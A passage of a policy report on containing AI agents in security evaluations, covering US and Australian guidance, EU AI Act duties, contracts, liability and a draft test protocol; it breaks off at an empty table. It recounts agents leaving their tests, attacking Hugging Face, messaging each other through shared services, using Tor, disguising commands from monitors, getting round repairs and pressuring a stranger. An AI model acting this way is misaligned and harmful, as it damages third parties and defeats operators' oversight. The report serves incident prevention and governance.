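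Another option is to show the full transcripts only to approved investigators, as OpenAI did. This protects the victims better but creates more copies for attackers to steal. METR reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried in May to reach its internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but treated both events as near misses.

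Irregular argues that organisations should agree on a framework for sharing transcripts before anything goes wrong. Otherwise, the evaluator, the developer and their lawyers have to negotiate while victims wait. Victims mostly need the times of the activity, the addresses and accounts involved, and the credentials the agent took, and they need these sooner than a transcript. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two investigations by comparing details like these. An evaluator could send them within hours and decide about the transcript later, after the victim has fixed the weakness and had a chance to object to any identifying details.

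Better tools may also make transcripts more useful to recipients. UK AISI has released Transect, free software that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record. An investigator with a transcript of 30 hours of work needs that help to find the few turns in which the agent left its scope.

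## Official guidance on securing agent tests

Since the summer's incidents, two governments have published advice on the test environment. On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. Both documents start from the risk that an agent will harm someone during a test, which the measurement standards barely consider.

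CAISSI did NIST's share of the American work, alongside the National Security Agency and CISA, which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. These agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, where most people would write "AI". The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) describes them as especially relevant to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

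### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an event in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise either the operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task or the operator's means of human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. The EU's NIS2 Directive on network security has a similar category for events that could have compromised data or services but did not.

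By this definition, a control incident does not have to affect anyone outside the organisation. OpenAI therefore probably had one by 26 May, when its agents were already reaching the internet through the package service, more than six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. An organisation that treated the first unauthorised connection as an incident would have had time to prevent the attack.

Including implicit limits helps in cases like AISI's. The institute had not told its agents what they could not do online, but inventing people to pressure a stranger clearly went beyond the task. The agencies also say a control incident could involve exploiting a "misconfiguration introduced by human error". An evaluator can therefore respond before deciding whether the network or the model was at fault.

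The definition of a control incident leaves some cases unclear. Anthropic's prompt told Claude Opus 4.7 to attack a company with a certain name and did not limit where the model could look for the flag. An AI company could argue that this was not a control incident because it had told the model to attack. The better reading is that the instruction covered only the simulated company, but the definition does not rule out the argument.

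The agencies count an action caused by an adversarial prompt injection as instructed, so they do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. It is unclear whether another agent in the same test can be an "adversarial source". About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, many after reading messages from other agents. If those other agents qualify as adversarial sources, an organisation might count only the agents that started the attack.

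The agencies also distinguish control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its data. The attack on Hugging Face was both. An agent that moved a robot arm or spent money without permission might cause only a control incident.

This is a change from NIST's thinking before the summer. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop on 14 May, proposed two categories, one for attacks on AI systems and one for harm from their misuse or malfunction. The working definition of the second category required harm. The examples of malfunction included false statements, reward hacking and flattery that encourages delusions, but not an agent leaving its test. By October, the agencies had written a document devoted to that problem and dropped harm from the definition.

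### The ten American practices

The agencies arrange the practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Validating and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence<br>6. Limiting and shutting down unwanted activity |
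| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Informing the public |

The first practice has ten parts, beginning with least privilege. Nine of them refer to existing security guidance, mostly NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general set of security goals. Security teams that already use the framework can fit these into their normal work. The exception is the advice to give agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and any "bounds, restrictions, or rules of engagement". This advice has no obvious equivalent in ordinary computer security, because conventional software does not choose its own targets.

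This advice addresses one of the faults in AISI's test, which had no such rules for the internet. It would have helped less in the Irregular tests, where Anthropic's prompt was clear but wrong about internet access. The agencies ask for clear instructions, but they do not ask anyone to check that the instructions match the agent's actual network access. They also recommend testing the controls before use, which would probably reveal a mismatch if the tester had read the prompt.

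NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting internet access to a strict allowlist where possible and routing any connection the agent needs through a monitored gateway. The gateway matters because agents can misuse even a permitted site, as AISI's did with GitHub. The agencies do not say what a gateway should block, so the test's designer has to decide.

"Single-use infrastructure" means that the evaluator builds fresh machines for a run and discards them afterwards, so an agent cannot leave files on its machine for the next one to find. Fresh machines alone would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from exchanging messages through a shared service, or AISI's from doing so through a public website. The agencies therefore also ask organisations to find and restrict every route for unauthorised communication, on internal and external systems. They ask the same for every "persistence mechanism", meaning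 a way for an agent to leave something that outlasts its run.

Official guidance singles out routes by which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring. An agent could use such a route to hand work to a second model whose reasoning and output nobody records. Many sandboxes already contain a connection to a model, including the one AISI used to test OpenClaw.

Organisations should also write a control policy, which sets out in advance how they will respond to particular events, and build systems that enforce it automatically. For example, a policy might freeze an agent's machine when it first connects to an unlisted address, and end the run if the agent uses a real company's password. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to make this kind of decision themselves, and they let the test continue. A policy written before the test would have made the decision less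 dependent on how much they knew that day.

The agencies want both people and AI systems to attack the controls before a test begins. They would use AI attackers only where an out-of-scope action could not harm "critical systems", a term that is not in their list of definitions. This would rule out using a new model to attack its own sandbox if an escape could harm such a system. The document lists AI attack testing for critical systems as an area for future work.

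Scoring the severity of incidents is another area for future work. The agencies say some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity, but for now they ask each organisation to set its own criteria and scores. Two companies could therefore score the same break-in differently and follow different practices afterwards. Scores would also help organisations handle large numbers of events. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer.

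Organisations should run drills to prepare their staff and create a channel for outsiders to report incidents. The channel is useful only if victims know whom to contact. Hugging Face published its account of the attack without naming OpenAI, and would not have known which company's channel to use. An evaluator could help by adding a recognisable label and a contact address to its agents' outgoing traffic, but a capable agent might bypass the label, as AISI's agent did when it used Tor.

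### Detecting, recovering and reporting

The agencies treat securing the monitors as a separate practice from monitoring. The distinction is useful because investigators of the Hugging Face attack found agents disguising the commands they ran. Johnson reports that the agencies recommend outside monitoring tools to stop models from accessing tools or privileges they should not have. Cybersecurity experts say the summer's test environments lacked such monitoring tools.

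METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson writes that the guidance cautions against relying on AI alone for this. However, the passage quoted in support is about attacking the controls before they are used, a step in which the agencies want people involved as well as AI. It is weaker evidence about who should monitor a test while it runs.

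Before agents resume work after an incident, the organisation should verify and strengthen their containment. Fixing the known flaw is not enough. After OpenAI repaired its package service in July, agents got around the repair within about a day of the restart. According to Johnson, the guidance also says company leaders should be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the relevant risks. Involving them in the decision to pause could delay stopping an agent that is already attacking someone. It would be safer to let the system or on-call staff stop the run and require a senior person's approval to restart it.

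Incident response, incident reporting and information sharing have different purposes. Incident response limits the damage and involves the affected parties while events are still unfolding. Incident reporting formally notifies a government body, usually within a fixed period. Information sharing is a continuing exchange meant to prevent later incidents. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's slides for the May workshop, makes a similar distinction.

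The Forum warned against reporting deadlines that leave too little time for thorough analysis, and warned that a duty to report does not give anyone the ability to respond. The concern about deadlines is reasonable for reports to government, because early accounts can be wrong, as Anthropic's first judgement of its models showed. But it is a poor reason to delay warning a victim, who can replace stolen credentials before anyone understands why the agents took them.

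### The Australian guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote its guidance mainly for senior leaders, such as chief information security officers, who authorise hacking tests of AI systems and answer for the risks, but also for the technical teams that run the tests. It covers organisations that measure a model's hacking ability and those that want to use AI in their own cyber defences. It would therefore apply to a bank trying out an agent that hunts for intruders, even if the bank never tests an unreleased model.

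The guidance focuses on higher-risk tests. A test qualifies if the agent has access to code execution, tools, credentials or networks, or if the organisation has reduced or disabled the model's safeguards to measure its full ability. A short, closely supervised test with a real password would therefore qualify, whereas the American practices are mainly for long tasks with little supervision.

The publication lists four key actions:

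- Threat modelling, which means working out before the test how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access.
- Limiting permissions and using short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly.
- Testing the emergency shutdown and making sure operators can isolate systems or stop the test.
- Fixing vulnerabilities and using the lessons of incidents and past tests to improve later ones.

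The third action involves rehearsing how to stop an agent as well as building a way to do it, because untested controls may not work. A rehearsal might have revealed the broken exit command in Anthropic's January incident, or the model version that OpenAI's staff missed in their July shutdown.

The American advice to write clear instructions does not conflict with the publication's warning against relying solely on prompts or built-in safeguards, because the American practices also include technical limits.

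The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) uses "testing harness" more broadly than most evaluators do, to mean the software that runs an agent plus the controls, monitoring, procedures and infrastructure around the agent. OpenAI uses "harness" for the software alone. If a contract says only that the evaluator will provide the harness, the developer may assume that this includes containment and the evaluator may not. The ASD has also published separate guidance on how an agent's harness affects security, governance and operational risk.

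The guidance on testing excludes production environments, the live systems in which organisations use agents, and refers readers to the directorate's earlier advice on adopting agents for those. Neither document clearly covers some tests, such as the Singapore and Korea study of data leaks, which tested agents on office work with a connection to a real Slack workspace. The study was not a test of hacking ability, a trial for cyber defence, or ordinary use of a finished product. Yet an agent in such a test could send a real person an unintended message.

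### Guidance from other bodies

Most other official guidance covers incidents in general and includes little on how to build a test. Raunak and Cihon's May list of existing resources included ISO/IEC 25870 from the international standards bodies, a book on incident response from Japan's AI safety institute, and NIST's general guide to handling computer security incidents. An evaluator could use these to organise its response after an agent escapes, but would still need advice on preventing the escape.

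The UK's AISI has published a description of the changes it made after its July incident, in the hope that they would help others doing similar work. It chose these changes for its own tests. AISI also has a wider programme on best practice, in which it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" (AISI, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

Australia has also studied the problem from the victim's side. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* followed an OpenAI incident that affected Services Australia, the agency that delivers welfare payments. The review examines whether the government is ready for risks from AI, and covers technical procedures, escalation and information sharing between agencies. Potential victims need plans for these too, because even a well-run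 test can fail.

### Coverage of an agent test

The table compares the two government documents with the measurement guidance from OpenAI, the Forum and the International Network. "Specified" means that the guidance gives a definite instruction on a subject, and "mentioned" means that it only raises the subject. The Australian entries are based on the publication's summary, statement of purpose and key actions, so the full publication may cover more. The American entries on monitoring and notification are based on the titles of the practices.

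| Part of the test | US key practices | Australian guidance | Measurement standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Specified: limit access to what the task needs | Specified: limit permissions and use short-lived credentials | Mentioned: OpenAI wants reports to name the tools |
| Scope | Specified: give agents the task's scope and rules of engagement | Mentioned: do not rely solely on prompts | Absent: OpenAI's list for reports omits scope |
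| Isolation | Specified: use single-use infrastructure where possible and attack the controls before use | Specified: design a secure environment to contain the agent | Mentioned: the Network advises "sandboxing environments carefully" |
| Internet access | Specified: use an allowlist where possible and a monitored gateway | Mentioned: consider how agents could misuse network access | Specified: the Network advises disabling access "where not essential" |
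| Deployment conditions | Mentioned: the practices "may also apply to deployers" | Mentioned: trials for cyber defence are included, production systems are not | Specified: the Network wants reports to state whether safeguards were on |
| Monitoring | Specified: monitor for unexpected activity and validate the monitors | Mentioned: monitoring is a key consideration | Specified: the Network asks for complete logs |
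| Stopping | Specified: build ways to block, contain or end activity rapidly | Specified: test emergency shutdown procedures | Absent: OpenAI's list for reports omits it |
| Notification | Specified: coordinate with affected parties, notify government and inform the public | Mentioned: plan the response to incidents | Absent: the Network's guide does not say whom to tell |
| Independent checking | Specified: work with independent external auditors and evaluators | Absent from the key actions | Mentioned: the Forum describes outside review of a developer's tests |

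The American practices include instructions on every subject except deployment conditions. The measurement standards do not cover scope, stopping or notification, which matter most when an agent acts on people or systems outside the test.

The measurement standards go further than both governments' guidance only on deployment conditions. But reporting whether a safeguard was on does not protect the people an office agent might write to.

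### Missing measures and undivided duties

Organisations would find it hard to prove they had followed this guidance. None of the ten technical controls in the American document contains a number. An organisation must be able to stop an agent "rapidly", a word that could describe both OpenAI's 35 seconds and AISI's shutdown within an hour of an alert. The Australian key actions call for credentials that are "short-lived" and that staff can revoke "quickly", but also give no figures.

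The instructions to test the controls have no pass mark either. OpenAI had "tested and validated" its sandbox before its agents broke out, so it could have claimed to follow that advice. An auditor would need to know who attacked the sandbox during testing, with which models, for how long, and whether they also attacked the package service. A fixed standard might soon become outdated as models improve, and NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technical solutions to change the details. But without some measure, even a careless evaluator could claim to have complied.

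The guidance also leaves open how a lab and an outside evaluator should divide the work. The American practices apply to organisations "training or evaluating" agents, and the definition of a control incident depends on limits set by "the operator", which the agencies do not define. In the tests at Irregular, Anthropic wrote the prompt and supplied the model, while Irregular built the network, so either could be the operator. Each company could have read the practices and expected the other to test the connection, watch the run or warn the victims.

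Advice to work with outside evaluators doesn't solve this problem, since Irregular was an outside evaluator. Someone also has to check the evaluator's environment. According to Johnson, critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on small research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use more established security firms. Such firms may be well suited to testing a network boundary but less able to explain why a model crossed it, which requires experience with model behaviour and access to the model's reasoning.

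NIST plans to clarify the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users, but does not name third-party evaluators among them. The plan appears in NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced a report on the May workshop and also lists future work on evidence, information sharing and incident response.

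## Laws, contracts and commitments that could make a protocol binding

The American and Australian guidance is voluntary. Laws on advanced AI impose duties almost entirely on developers. An outside evaluator is bound mainly by its contract with the developer and by ordinary laws against breaking into computers.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it asks of agent tests | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
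| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | Fines and limits on sales |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Use outside evaluators, with exceptions | Through the Act |
| US framework for cyber tests | Nobody | Submit models for testing before release | None |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report a narrow class of incidents | Civil penalties |
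| Paris Call | Nobody in law | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" | None |
| Contract for a test | The developer and the evaluator | Whatever they agree | Loss of access, or a lawsuit |
| Computer-misuse law | Everyone | Stay out of systems without permission | Prosecution and, in some countries, lawsuits |

### What the EU asks of developers

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers must evaluate their most advanced models to find and reduce "systemic" risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still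 meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does.

The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model before release, in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for a qualified evaluator but failed to appoint one, provided it accounts for the extra uncertainty.

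An independent evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A business like Irregular, whose customers are AI companies, could struggle to meet this requirement, though a firm with several clients might argue that it does not depend on any one of them.

Under the Code, testers must be able to draw out as much from the model as a relevant attacker could, and must also match the tools and software that customers are likely to use. Where appropriate, outside evaluators should get access to the model's written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, which is far more than evaluators usually get.

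These provisions encourage tests that could endanger outsiders, but the Code has little guidance on containing them. It mentions sandboxes only as a way to stop a model from copying out its own weights. To qualify, an evaluator must have expertise, handle information securely and promise confidentiality, but it could meet these requirements with a test network open to the internet. Loss of control is among the risks that developers must reduce throughout a model's life, and the AI Office could argue that this includes testing safely. However, the Code gives evaluators no instructions on scope, internet access or stopping a run.

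One clause could make monitoring harder because it bars the developer from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an outside test without the evaluator's express permission. The evaluator could avoid this by agreeing in advance that the developer may monitor the run only for safety.

Signatories promise an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 25 July. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, so its report would have been due by 29 July. The five days start when the developer learns of the breach, so an outside evaluator that noticed a break-in first and didn't tell the developer would delay the report to the regulator.

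Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. They argue that the Act required this report but may not require one for future incidents. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) describes a May incident that OpenAI did not report, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file the report the Act required.

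### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, and restrict or recall a model from the EU market. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises a regulation, in force since 10 August, that covers how developers must give access and how the Commission selects independent experts. Unlike private evaluators, outside evaluators working for the Commission could therefore have access that a developer cannot refuse.

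The AI Office may have too few staff to use these powers widely. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended a team of 200, with 100 working on safety.

In late August, the Commission confirmed that it had sent its first requests for information to more than 30 developers. The requests cover security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission is therefore asking about containment, although the Code contains little about it.

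By mid-October, the AI Office was looking specifically at the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission says its panel of independent scientists also held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

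On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

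### Whether a test before release counts as research

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Zhang Ying (2026), in a legal commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, calls this a structural gap, because OpenAI's agents were in internal testing when they escaped. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market. He said experts have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release.

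The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The text of the EU AI Act gives some support to both sides of the debate over whether it covers models a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memo from Apollo Research, sets out four arguments that it does, then tests them against two exceptions. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8), as adopted in 2024, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". That phrase fits a test that deliberately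 gives an agent live internet access better than a sealed test from which an agent escapes, because nobody planned the sealed test as a real-world one.

The Commission's case is strongest for models that customers already use or that the developer later releases. It is weaker for OpenAI's research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply even to such models. The question matters for the Hugging Face case because the research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack, according to OpenAI's report. A wide exemption would also leave out some of the most hazardous tests, which use new models with their safeguards switched off.

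Even if the Commission wins this argument, its usual remedies may not suit a testing accident. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer can say it has shut down the model involved and is using another. Pandit suggests regulators could instead require specific precautions, such as restricting internet access until the developer fixes the problem.

### American rules and the Paris Call

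Following an executive order of 2 June, the White House completed a framework in early August for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. The tests would take place before release, but the government can only invite companies to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

State laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four types of incident involve actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth type is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows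 a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face attack met every part of this definition. They thought the risk of catastrophe would be the hardest part to show, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Investigators later found that some agents had disguised their commands, which strengthens the case for deception but does little to show catastrophic risk.

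The definition fits outside tests even less well, because it covers only deception of the developer. It does not seem to cover an agent that deceived only the evaluator, or one that deceived only a stranger, as an agent in AISI's test tried to do. Arnold and Llerena want the laws to cover unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is harmed, and to give governments more information about unreleased models.

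SB 53 could still help enforce a testing protocol. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a developer wrote a protocol into its framework, California could penalise the developer for not following it, but the law would not cover the evaluator.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, has more signatories but is less binding. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. TNW's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Call also does not specify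 who decides when testing is appropriate, so a company could refuse an outside test by claiming that it was not. The commitment to share alerts may be more useful, because a warning about one evaluator's open network could have helped that evaluator's other clients.

### What a contract can add

Developers typically give evaluators non-public access through "bespoke contracts with terms rarely visible to the public", according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The publicly known terms mostly concern secrecy and publication, such as METR's non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI and OpenAI's right to approve METR's text. Anthropic says it has also set requirements for partners that run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. The companies' accounts of the summer's incidents do not seem to explain who would have to compensate a victim.

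A contract can impose duties on the evaluator that the AI Act and SB 53 do not. For example, the developer could refuse to activate the model until the evaluator has tried to connect to the internet from the agent's machine and shown that the connection fails. The developer can enforce this condition without going to court because it controls access to the model. In return, the evaluator could ask for rights of its own, such as checking that the developer's prompt describes the network correctly before the first run.

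Audit rights would let the developer, or a security firm acting for both parties, inspect the evaluator's environment and logs. They matter most after an accident, when the evaluator may have reasons not to share everything. The evaluator could keep its test tasks secret by limiting an inspection to the network and the monitoring system.

A contract that required the evaluator to tell the developer about a suspected break-in within, say, two hours would fix the problem with the EU's five-day deadline, because the developer would learn of the break-in in time to report it promptly. The contract also needs an exception to its confidentiality clause that lets the evaluator warn victims. Otherwise the evaluator might hesitate, because a warning would reveal that it was testing an unreleased model.

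Liability terms decide which party ultimately pays. If an agent causes €2 million of damage and the contract limits the evaluator's liability to its €200,000 fee, the developer could recover at most that fee from the evaluator. But the victim never agreed to the limit, so it could still sue the evaluator for the full amount if it had a valid claim. A small evaluator might be unable to pay, which is a reason to require insurance. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle which AI risks insurers may exclude.

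Contracts also have weaknesses as a source of safety rules. Usually only the parties can enforce them, and the parties can agree to waive any term when a release date is near. An evaluator that depends on a developer for work is unlikely to sue it. Contracts negotiated in secret can also differ between clients, so an evaluator might run similar tests under different rules.

### Proposals for compulsory audits and tests

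Brundage and colleagues propose a system in which auditors use non-public information to check developers' claims about safety and security. Four assurance levels would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The first matches the best current practice. The second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more access and relies less on what the company says. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth.

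Their plan would also regulate the auditors through accreditation, disclosure of financial ties and standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would make a testing protocol enforceable against evaluators, because a firm that ran tests carelessly could lose its accreditation. None of the proposal's eight principles specifically covers containing an agent during a test, so the conditions for accreditation would need to include it. Several of the contributors work for organisations that could win business from such a system, including METR and Apollo Research.

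In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require frontier labs to assess their risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators on site. Under it, the government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

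Anthropic can afford compliance more easily than a new competitor, and it already has close relationships with some likely testers. But it would be odd for a company to seek a government power to halt its own training purely for its own advantage. The risk of regulatory capture depends largely on who writes the testing standard and who chooses and pays the evaluators, so Brundage and colleagues' rules on independence would address part of Sacks's objection.

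Mandatory testing would also mean more tests of powerful agents with their safeguards off. A law that required these tests without setting a containment standard could put more outsiders at risk.

### Liability when an agent enters a real system

A developer can authorise an evaluator to attack the developer's own computers, but not anyone else's. Zhang points out that a human who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a series of crimes.

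Those crimes are harder to apply to the people who run a test, because the main offences depend on what a person knew or intended. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person who uses a computer to gain unauthorised access commits an offence if they know the access is unauthorised. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act likewise generally requires intentional access without authorisation. An evaluator that sincerely believed its network was closed would therefore have a good defence. A written statement by the agent that its target was a real company would not prove that any person knew this.

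The defence becomes much weaker once staff learn what the agent is doing. If they saw it attacking a stranger's system and let the run continue, a prosecutor could argue that they knowingly allowed the access. Evaluators therefore have a legal as well as a moral reason to stop a suspicious run before investigating it.

A victim might do better with a civil claim for negligence, which usually depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. After this summer, an evaluator could hardly argue that an agent leaving its test was unforeseeable. A court might also treat the voluntary American and Australian guidance as evidence of what a careful tester does. But some courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and the developer and evaluator might blame each other, for example when one wrote the prompt and the other built the network.

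The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates individuals, so it would probably not help the companies that agents attacked. It also lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it did not want the accident, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it.

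Courts have had few chances to settle these questions. Hugging Face did not publicly seek to hold OpenAI liable, according to Zhang, and worked with OpenAI to repair the damage.

Evaluators may want legal protection before they take on risky tests. The Code forbids signatories from retaliating against independent evaluators of released models who meet certain conditions, such as not intentionally endangering the public. But this protects evaluators only from the developer. A victim could still sue them, and a prosecutor could still bring charges. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal "safe harbors" for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. To extend safe harbors to agent tests, lawmakers would first need a definite containment standard that evaluators must meet to qualify.

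## What a shared protocol would have to specify

Several organisations have promised a common standard for running agent tests safely, and some have written parts of one. None seems to have published a complete protocol by early December 2026.

### The efforts so far

The most detailed rules come from a developer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the practices the company now asks of every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the agent works in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. An evaluator that needs internet access for a test has to work out with Anthropic whether the two of them can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. The practices also cover checks before a test, the wording of prompts and live monitoring. Anthropic says it follows them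 in its own tests and will refine them with its partners.

Anthropic's list leaves out who approves a test, how to keep runs separate, what records to keep and how soon to warn a victim. It also applies only to Anthropic's partners, so an evaluator with four clients could end up with four sets of rules.

OpenAI has published less on containment than it promised. It does not seem to have published the results of the review of third-party testing that it promised in August, and no account seems to have appeared of the meetings it planned for "the coming weeks" with national institutes, evaluators and other labs. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September. One principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. OpenAI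 also wants to extend outside assessment to the training stage, and its conditions for such assessment include robust security and a clear division of responsibilities.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the company's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that they would not get the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. The dispute is about how much outsiders may see at OpenAI, and settling it would not produce rules for containing an agent.

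In August, Irregular announced a white paper on best practice and said it would use the paper to discuss standards for internet access. OpenAI said it would contribute. The paper does not seem to have come out yet.

AISI began a programme on technical best practice on 12 October, after the British prime minister promised at the United Nations to work towards standards for the most capable systems. AISI hopes the results could later inform formal standards. The programme mainly covers what developers do, so it may not settle the duties of evaluators.

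Other groups have worked on related problems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how the industry tests for dangerous abilities. METR has published the isolation settings of its platform, which other evaluators can copy. Hurel and colleagues propose three tasks for the field but leave the rules still to be written. The tasks are to agree on terms and access levels, turn secure access into shared standards, and collect feedback to keep the standards up to date.

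Together, these efforts and the official guidance cover most of the subjects a protocol needs, but they rarely give figures or specify which party does what. Filling in a protocol for one test is the easiest way to see what is missing.

### An example test

In this invented example, a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. It hires an outside evaluator to test whether the model could take over a company's network without human help. The evaluator has built a cyber range of 40 machines that simulates a freight company's network. The agent starts on a nearly empty machine and has to download its attack tools. The evaluator plans 60 runs of up to eight hours each.

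The last column of each table shows where each entry comes from. "Invented" marks a choice made for this example, which a real protocol might set differently.

### Agreeing on the test

Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* recommends settling four things before designing tests: the decision the results will inform, the threat, the abilities that matter for it, and the thresholds. Settling these first also helps with safety, because the threat and abilities being tested determine what access the agent needs. An agent being tested on breaking into machines needs attack tools but doesn't need to contact strangers. An evaluator that has written down what access is needed can refuse a later request for internet access that the test doesn't need.

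| Field | Entry | Responsible | Proof | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
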